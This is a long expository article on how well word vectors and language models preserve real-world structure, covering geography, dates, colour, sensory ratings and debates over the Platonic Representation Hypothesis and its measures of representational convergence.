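A static vector has to combine all of a word's meanings. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), Arora and colleagues proposed in 2016 that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning. The vector for "tie" would then lie between clothing words and words related to its other meanings. *The cell as a token* (2025) points out that such in-between positions make distances less meaningful across the whole space. The vector for "Portland" mixes the city in Oregon with the one in Maine, and its position may not match either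 city.

Ambiguous words can hide a structure completely. Storan and colleagues looked for the positions of stars and constellations in text. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence was unrelated to position in the sky (a correlation of 0.01), because most uses of these names there have nothing to do with the sky. Leo, for instance, is also a first name. In four guides to observing the stars, which total only 131,000 words and other tokens, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.45. The researchers chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides passed a test for this correlation. About one of the 24 would pass by luck, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. The contrast with Wikipedia is still striking, given how much shorter the guides are.

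Training begins with random vectors, and *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the vectors of less frequent words still correlate with their starting points when training ends, so part of a rare word's position is random. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that frequent words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. Raw distances between the vectors for cities may therefore partly reflect how often people write about each city, even if the directions of the vectors match the map.

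### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover only word vectors, and the main version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, although about half of those in the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues give another version that allows for negative eigenvalues. The main version still correctly predicts the shapes of the modes and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size. Storan and colleagues add that many families of words have no such symmetry.

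For large language models, the evidence is a comparison by Karkada and colleagues, who ran the names of months, years and states through Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and found the same circle, open curve and slowly varying maps. Other work gives reasons to expect some carry-over. Several studies have found that language models learn word-pair statistics early in training, before more complicated patterns. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also reports that the average effect of attention in real models correlates strongly with co-occurrence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that once the subjects and objects of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, occurred together often enough on average, a single linear map could usually take the subject's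 vector to the object's, even early in training.

Unlike static vectors, however, language models can use context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the word "May", the word's vector stayed off the circle in every layer. When they specified in the prompt that the word was a month of the year, the distortion faded from layer to layer. No theory yet explains how this happens.

The way a model splits text into tokens also distorts its geometry. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. Its strongest mode for the US states mostly separates two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. Neither pattern reflects history, geography or what people wrote about them.

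A circle in a large model may also not mean that the model treats the circle as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the days of the week, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the vectors for the seven days and moved a day's vector around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states rather than a continuous range.

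If the ring represented continuous time, the vector for late Monday would lie partway to Tuesday's. Clock times shifted a day's vector in the right direction, but by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the vector along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

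None of this conflicts with the co-occurrence theory, which gives positions only for words that people use. English has no words for points between Monday and Tuesday on the scale of days, so the theory gives no positions there. For months, dates provide the points in between. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the vectors for all 365 dates lay along the curve that the theory predicts.

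## How closely the geometry of language models matches the world

The fullest measurements of the whole chain, from world to model, concern places and dates. Besides places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 with five other sets of names. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, they found:

| What the probe predicts | Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error without the item's own group |
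|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 7.1% | 16.4% (country) |
| Position of US places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 12.1% | 18.8% (state) |
| Position of New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 26.2% | 43.3% (borough) |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 11.9% (century) |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 10.5% | 12.2% (decade) |
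| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 20.0% (year) |

The proximity error for Reno is the share of places that the probe puts closer to Reno's true position than it puts Reno itself. Random guessing gives 50%. For the last column, the probe was tested on a whole group, such as a country, that had been left out of its training.

Using a small neural network as a more flexible probe raised the R² for places worldwide only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a weighted sum already predicted the coordinates nearly as well. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

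### What country labels achieve on their own

A map can have an R² above 0.91 without showing where places lie within their countries. When Barenholtz used the average position of each country as the prediction for every place in it, the R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Countries lie so far apart that a place's position within its country hardly affects the score. Similarly, predicting the year of someone's death from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00, to two decimals.

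Word associations are a good guide to which country a place is in. In static vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities, though none of these words gives a coordinate.

Static vectors also mix up places that share a name, such as the two Portlands. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec as well, a method that gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. Each Portland then has its own vector, though no network has processed either name. On 5,984 places that the probes had not seen in training, the results were:

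| Vectors | R² (latitude, longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in a name | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the words in a name | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.09 | 2,880 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,450 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,190 km |
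| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 760 km |

Half of the predictions from Llama-2-7B are off by more than 760 km, nearly the distance from Reno to San Diego, even though their R² is about 0.9.

Giving each place its own vector closes more than half of the gap between averaged word vectors and Llama-2-7B. For year of death, the gap nearly disappears, with an R² of 0.80 against Llama's 0.82. The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia2Vec, because a language model has to work out which place a name refers to, whereas Wikipedia2Vec is given that information. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, which supplied the names.

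Wikipedia2Vec and Pythia have about the same R², but Pythia's typical error is only half as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must make some very large errors that offset its greater accuracy on ordinary places. To judge whether a model has a usable map, readers should probably check the median error as well.

The third column shows how well each probe orders places within a country. All of them do it poorly, partly because a probe that minimizes error over the whole world mainly learns to separate countries. Barenholtz removed from the Llama-2-7B vectors everything that a linear fit could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed whatever averaged static word vectors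 could predict. So Llama-2-7B does hold some local geography that those word vectors lack, but the usual score barely reflects it.

Nothing similar happened for dates. Within centuries, the correlation for Llama-2-7B was 0.12 before the removal and 0.13 after it.

### Giving the probe less help

Leaving a whole country out of the probe's training tests whether the probe itself supplies the layout of the countries. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, the proximity error for places worldwide more than doubled, to 16.4%, but stayed far below 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the geography is in the model and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. Labels for larger regions could produce the same result, as they acknowledge, because a probe trained without France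 can still learn from the rest of western Europe.

Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and the probes failed to locate places on those continents with every set of vectors. For Llama-2-7B, the R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average position for every place. When the probe was trained without places in the Americas, its median error in longitude there was 152°.

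The shape of the globe could explain why a linear probe trained on the other continents failed on the longitude of the Americas, but not why it failed on their latitude too. If a model arranged places as they lie on a globe, longitude would not be a straight direction in its space, and the probe would get it badly wrong for the Americas even if the arrangement were perfect. Latitude, however, would run nearly straight from pole to pole.

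Language models predicted the dates of historical figures better than static word vectors, which capture word associations, though their scores were still low. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and held out each in turn. The R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors, including those with one vector per person.

Other methods rely less on the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single units inside the model whose activity follows position or date. The activity of one unit in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although nobody had trained it to track them. When they set this unit's activity to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a work was written. They found such units by comparing each one with the probe's direction, so the probe guided the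 search but can't have produced the unit's behaviour.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked without a trained probe. They used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. They built a time axis for American State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by adding the vectors of a few of the latest speeches and subtracting those of a few of the earliest. Then they ranked all the speeches by how closely their vectors pointed along this axis, and the ranking followed the true order fairly well. Only a few speeches were used to build the axis, so the order of the others must come from their vectors. That order may still reflect changes in vocabulary, because presidents in 2019 talked about different things from presidents in 1988.

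### Colour words

The early paper *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* compared 18 common colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with the CIELAB colour space, in which distances roughly follow how different two colours look to people. All three models are now very old.

The raw distances agreed only slightly. In sentences that were identical apart from the colour word, the best layer of BERT reached a Kendall rank correlation of 0.24, and static word vectors reached 0.23. Kendall's correlation tends to be lower than the more familiar kinds. A value of 0.24 means that the vectors and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

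A fitted linear map did much better. It explained more of the variation in CIELAB positions than a map fitted to shuffled colours, by 0.76 for BERT and by 0.70 to 0.72 for simple counts of neighbouring words.

But that score partly reflects how people named the colours. The map had to predict the positions of colour chips, and a chip has no vector of its own, so the team gave each one an average of word vectors, weighted by how many of 51 Americans had used each word for it. If 70% of people call a chip blue and the rest call it green, its vector is 0.7 times the vector for "blue" plus 0.3 times the vector for "green". A linear map could recover those percentages even if the 18 word vectors were random, and the percentages already locate the chip fairly well, because they come from people who were looking at it. Shuffling the colours does not reveal this problem, because it also breaks the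 link between the chips and their names. The information in the percentages may be why simple counts scored nearly as well as BERT. The comparison of raw distances avoids this flaw and gives a more modest result.

Newer work also finds a weak match. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only models arrange colour words in a compact pattern that different languages partly share. The pattern agrees only weakly with CIELAB, and this agreement is strongest in the middle layers and disappears by the output. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) likewise describes a match that appears and then disappears. Researchers who look only at the last layer may therefore miss the match, while those who report the best of several dozen layers will overstate it a little. Barenholtz avoided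 this overstatement by choosing the layer on separate data.

### Matching colours without their names

All these comparisons begin by specifying which vector belongs to which colour. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, left that information out. For a set of 93 colours, they had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision of how different the colours in each pair were. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. This produced one table of dissimilarities for people and one for each model. A program then had to match the rows of different tables using only the numbers in them.

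The program looks for the assignment that minimizes

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j for people, D′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity of colours k and l for the model, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the program assigns i to k. This is a relative of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, but it adds up squared differences instead of taking the largest one. The researchers used the true colours only at the end, to count how many matches were right.

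Matching is stricter than correlation because it also depends on the differences within a group, while a correlation can be high just because the model has the main groups right. Suppose a model of the four cities puts Portland, Reno and San Diego 1,000 km from one another and Toronto 3,400 km from each of them. Its distances have a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones, but without names they identify only Toronto. The other three cities are interchangeable, so guessing which is which would get two of the four right on average, counting Toronto.

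The results for people with typical colour vision were:

| Compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Chance level for matching is about 1.1%. CIELAB does nearly as well as GPT-4 on correlation but hardly better than chance on matching. The last row is important because GPT-4 could have computed its ratings from the amounts of red, green and blue given in a hex code. If it had, it would presumably have matched about as badly as those amounts did.

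The test can also be too strict. In many models the months lie roughly on a circle. If the circle were perfect, turning it by one month would leave every distance the same, so the program could do no better than chance, even though the correlation would be exactly 1. Matching works for colours because the human arrangement is lopsided. Matching is also sensitive to scale. People's ratings stop at 7, however different two colours are, and bending a scale in this way affects the matching but not a rank correlation. That may account for some of CIELAB's failure. For comparison, *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) treats matching 26.2% of 1,854 objects between people and a model trained on captioned images as a good result.

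Even so, 91.4% is a remarkable result for GPT-4, though it is less clear what it shows about text. GPT-4 also learned from images, and the ratings are its answers to questions, not its internal vectors, which Kawakita and colleagues could not obtain. Among the models in this test, GPT-3.5 is better evidence of what text alone provides. It matched 11.8%, and most of its mistakes seem to have been between similar colours.

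For colour, human ratings are a reasonable stand-in for the world, since how similar two colours look depends on who is looking, whereas the distance between two cities doesn't depend on the observer. Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red–green colour blindness, and only 7.5% of the colours matched between this group and people with typical vision.

### Feelings, senses and movements

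Human ratings also allow comparisons across thousands of ordinary words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used existing ratings of about 4,442 words. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't concern a particular sense or movement. Six measure how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a sense, such as smell, and five measure how much they use a part of the body, such as the torso.

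The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, GPT-4 and Gemini from images too. For each feature, they asked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no sign of this:

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
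|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movements (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the human level on any sense or on movement. But their ratings of pleasantness closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's average ratings.

Training on images may have helped. The more closely a feature is tied to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained about 26%. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. That seems somewhat optimistic for these models, because two models from the same company differ in more than whether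 they were trained on images, and Xu and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of images without details of the training. Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short of people on every sense.

Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may do badly on movements because of reporting bias, since few writers mention what their torso is doing when they pick up a box. They also suggest that such knowledge may depend on having a body.

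A model that gives poor ratings may still contain the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The training may have taught the model to report information it already had, or the human ratings may have supplied that information, much as the coordinates used to train a probe can supply a map. A model may also give good ratings when asked but not draw on the same knowledge otherwise. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 recent models list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, as people do in psychology experiments. It found a large and consistent gap between the models and people in how far those properties involved the senses, feelings and social life. Yet the same paper found features corresponding to such properties inside Google's Gemma models.

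Even very simple vectors carry information about emotion. Barenholtz took short stories that convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, and averaged the static vectors of all the words in each story. These averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Stories about grief use words associated with grief even when they never use the word itself. Static vectors also distinguished sentences about pain from similar sentences without pain fairly well, though language models did better.

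### Which domains come through

Small distances are among the features of geography that language models preserve worst. Of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, New York City gave the weakest results. When a borough was left out of the probe's training data, the probe's proximity error there was 43.3%, close to guessing. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, three more recent models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, were asked to describe places in Los Angeles or London from their coordinates. Two of them scored lower than descriptions picked at random from the same city's Airbnb listings, and Gemma scored only slightly higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the score rewards similar wording and a random listing is already written in the style of a listing. After further training on local listings, the models could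 reproduce descriptions of places they had seen. They did better in unfamiliar neighbourhoods when they received the location as a continuous signal instead of as digits.

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), Radouane, Moreno and Tamine asked small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models about British wards, the districts that elect local councillors. The models were moderately good at multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and borders. But unlike someone reading a map, they often gave inconsistent answers to a yes-or-no question and its opposite, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. Adding measured distances and the cutoff for "close" to the questions did not help.

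Language models capture features well when those features affect the vocabulary of a whole passage, such as which country a place is in, roughly when someone lived, and whether an experience is pleasant or sad. Even static word vectors contain a good deal of this information. Language models capture positions within a country weakly and positions within a city barely, at least in the models that researchers have probed. Text-only models are also poor at rating tastes, smells and movements. Colour is harder to classify. Text-only models reproduce the broad arrangement of colours, and GPT-4 reproduces nearly all of it, but GPT-4 was also trained on images.

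These results probably underestimate the best current models. Outsiders can't read the internal vectors of models whose weights are secret, so most of the probing has used small open models or old ones. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, larger models did better on every set of places, and the R² for New York City rose from 0.22 with the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.36 with the largest.

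## Which kinds of structure survive: neighbours, order and exact distances

Latitudes, dates and colours are convenient to test because people have measured them. Most of what people write about has no agreed coordinates. For example, there is no standard measure of the distance between a wedding and a football match. Researchers can still compare a language model with a model trained on pictures. If both arrange weddings, football matches and thousands of other things in similar ways, text has presumably kept some structure that photographs also contain.

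Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that image models and language models become more alike as they improve, because both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares pictures and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, and because larger models are more likely to find a good one.

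They also give a proof for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Two events then occur together exactly as often as their pictures do, and as their descriptions do. A certain kind of learner, much like word2vec, represents items as vectors, and the inner product of any two depends only on how much more often the items occur together than chance would predict. An image model and a text model of this kind would therefore learn the same inner products, apart from a constant.

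The proof assumes an isomorphism at the step where real text loses the most information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that, with lossy descriptions, agreement would rise only to a limit set by the information that pictures and text share.

### Counting shared neighbours

Their main evidence comes from the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. To compute it, one lists each item's k nearest items in each of two structures, finds the fraction of the k items that appear in both lists, and averages that fraction over all items.

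The sketch map from earlier, which puts Reno 600 km from San Diego instead of 790, makes a small example. Suppose it gets the other five distances exactly right. With k = 1, the lists are:

| City | Nearest on the true map | Nearest on the sketch | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | Reno | Reno | 1 |
| Reno | Portland | San Diego | 0 |
| San Diego | Reno | Reno | 1 |
| Toronto | Reno | Reno | 1 |

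The score is 0.75. With k = 2 it rises to 1, because Portland and San Diego are Reno's two nearest cities on both maps, and the score ignores their order. With k = 3 it would be 1 for any two maps, because each city's three nearest neighbours are all the other cities. For n items, unrelated structures score k/(n − 1) on average, or 1/3, 2/3 and 1 here for k = 1, 2 and 3.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. The study compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models. But the highest score was 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance, so even the best pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left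 open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that larger models might score higher for reasons unrelated to what they had learned. They compared the neighbour score with several global measures. The best known, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is roughly a correlation between two models' tables of inner products. Every pair of items counts towards CKA, however far apart.

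Larger models have longer vectors, and with only 1,024 items, long vectors give a CKA well above zero even when they are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a model with more layers has more chances to match well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own descriptions, and searching all the layers again. They repeated this many times and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If s is the score with the right captions, the calibrated score is

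(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 falls to 0.17. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only short distances, and found no agreement above chance. So the models' representations seemed to match in which items are close together but not in how close they are. The researchers proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than one overall geometry.

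### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be some other kind of vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 pictures but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The agreement between an image model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLlama, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only the nearest one.

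Comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer detail as the set grows. The ten nearest items make up about 1% of a set of 1,024, but less than one in a million of a set of 15 million. In the larger set, the image model may match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make, so the two disagree even though both matches are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% at every size, agreement hardly changed.

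The test getting harder does not fully explain the fall. Two OpenLlama models of different sizes agreed on 59% to 62% of their single nearest neighbours throughout, and DINOv2 also stayed much closer to an image model from another family. The score of 0.008 is also well above chance, which would be less than one in a million. An image model and a language model place a picture in roughly the same region, but its nearest neighbours there are mostly different. This fits the general rule that small gaps become unreliable first.

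Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024. The "local agreement" in Gröger and colleagues' paper is therefore agreement about the nearest 1%, which is still fairly coarse.

### Several captions, and longer ones

A picture can be captioned in many ways, and the same caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the neighbour score, using one collection with 12 generated pictures for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each real picture. Adding pictures per caption or captions per picture lowered the score.

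This is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks. With 12 pictures per caption, a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other pictures made from its own caption, whereas a caption's nearest neighbour has to be a different caption. The score therefore falls even if nothing is wrong with either model's geometry. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the score, and their adapted version, which adjusts for how crowded each region is, stayed stable.

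Huh and colleagues found that detailed captions agree better with pictures than summaries of the same captions do. To test whether missing detail explains the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe pictures at lengths of up to about 500 words. Agreement rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level that two image models reach with each other. Even with longer captions, agreement measured at ten neighbours still fell as the set grew.

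If captions only lacked detail, agreement should have kept rising. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each kind of model organizes fine detail consistently, but in its own way. As evidence, they split each model's geometry into modes, as in the theory of word vectors. With only the three largest modes, the rank correlation between the image model's distances and the language model's was 0.75. With all the modes, it fell to 0.55, while the correlation between models of the same kind barely fell.

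One of their results fits this pattern less well. For images within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the rank correlation between image and language models was 77% to 85% of the level for pairs of image models, compared with only 51% to 58% for all images. By this measure, image and language models do not always differ most on the finest distinctions.

Caption quality also affects whether better language models agree more with image models. Huh and colleagues reported this trend, but Koepke and colleagues found that recent models fall short of it when ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again using careful, detailed captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with an image model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a broad test of knowledge, compared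 with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Summaries of the detailed captions, a tenth as long, still gave 0.59, so length alone can't explain the difference. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematics problems.

With good captions, the neighbour score itself passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It was also higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained specifically to match pictures with text. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results again concern the nearest 1% of items.

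### Links and their lengths

The neighbour score uses nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all pairs and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances.

They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item. One builds it by starting with the shortest link and repeatedly adding the next shortest, skipping any that joins items already connected. On the true map of the four cities, this gives Portland–Reno, then Reno–San Diego, then Reno–Toronto. The sketch gives the same three links, but Reno–San Diego comes first. The two trees therefore agree completely, while the neighbour score at k = 1 is 0.75.

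You and colleagues reused the 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. Every pair agreed more than chance would predict, both on neighbours and on tree links, and larger models generally agreed more on both. Then they also required the lengths of shared links to match. They rescaled each model's distances to a common size and gave a shared link of length a in one model and b in the other the weight

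exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. (This τ is not the threshold used for calibration.)

| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test can only lower the weights, so agreement had to fall. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative. As models grow, they agree more about which items belong together, but their agreement about exact distances increases much less.

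Judging by the percentages, shared links typically seem to differ in length by 10% to 20%. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, most distances are similar, so an error of this size can be as large as the difference between a close neighbour and a fairly ordinary one.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different criteria. It calls one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The criteria then form a *lattice*, a partial ordering in which some are stronger than others and some can't be ranked against each other.

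Three altered versions of the four-city map show the main levels:

| What has to match the true map | Map at twice the size | Every distance squared | Sketch map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | No | No | No |
| Distances, apart from scale | Yes | No | No |
| Order of all the distances | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each city's two nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spanning tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

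Matching distances guarantee a matching order, and a matching order guarantees the same neighbours and the same tree, but the reverse doesn't hold. Neighbours and trees also don't determine each other. In the idealized world of Huh and colleagues, models agree on all distances, which is the strongest kind of match, but their evidence is a neighbour score, which measures one of the weakest.

The middle level, order, matters because two models' distances could differ but still have exactly the same order, if the only difference were that one model stretched long distances more than short ones. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of image and language models. They first fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any curve that keeps the order. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so the order of the distances must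 differ too. The rank correlation of 0.55 in Koepke and colleagues' work also suggests this.

### Where the studies disagree

Shi and colleagues challenge the calibration that removed the trend in CKA. Under that calibration, a large model can lose most of its score because of a layer that did not produce its best match. Suppose the best match, 0.5, comes from a layer where unrelated vectors would score 0.1, but another layer of the same model would reach 0.4 by chance. Searching all the layers after each shuffle sets the threshold near 0.4, so the calibrated score is 0.17. It would be 0.44 with the threshold for the layer that produced the best match.

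This seems to happen in practice. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems fair, though two of the families have only three sizes each.

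The same experiments also cast some doubt on what the trend in neighbours shows about larger models, because the trend depends heavily on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the BLOOMZ family at middle layers, the correlation between size and the neighbour score fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

Shi and colleagues are also sceptical of the spanning tree as a global measure. A tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and all three links in the four-city example are of this kind. In real models, about 88% of the shared tree links were too. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, still agreed more than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they agree more in larger models. The evidence for global agreement from You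 and colleagues is therefore weaker than the tree scores suggest.

On the larger sets of pictures, the dispute is mostly about interpretation. Shi and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues both attribute the fall in agreement at least partly to the finer scale. In Shi and colleagues' test, agreement between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, while agreement between Pythia models trained from different random starts hardly changed. A finer scale therefore doesn't reduce agreement by itself, but exposes a disagreement that was already there.

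Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing image and language representations. They argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist in larger models. This conflicts with the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, but the representations could still agree on coarse neighbourhoods. Even coarse agreement can be useful. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which a program matched pictures to ten category names using only the relations among the pictures and among the names. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

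### Following the world or following people

Even perfect agreement between an image model and a language model would not show that either matches the world. Suppose people photograph their dogs on beaches far more often than on the pavements where the dogs spend most of their time. Dogs and beaches would then appear together in pictures and in captions, and both models might place them close together because of what people like to photograph.

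The tests themselves add to this problem, because people chose the pictures on Wikipedia and wrote captions to go with them. According to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), researchers can also raise or lower the agreement between image models and language models by selecting pictures based on how well image models agree about them.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that a robust shared structure exists but reject the Platonic explanation. They suggest it may come from human biology, culture and the environments people live in, since all the data come from people on Earth. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly attributes agreement to shared constraints, such as training data and objectives. (An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that a particular creature can sense and act on.) Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers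 tend to favour models that behave like people, which could push models towards human-like representations.

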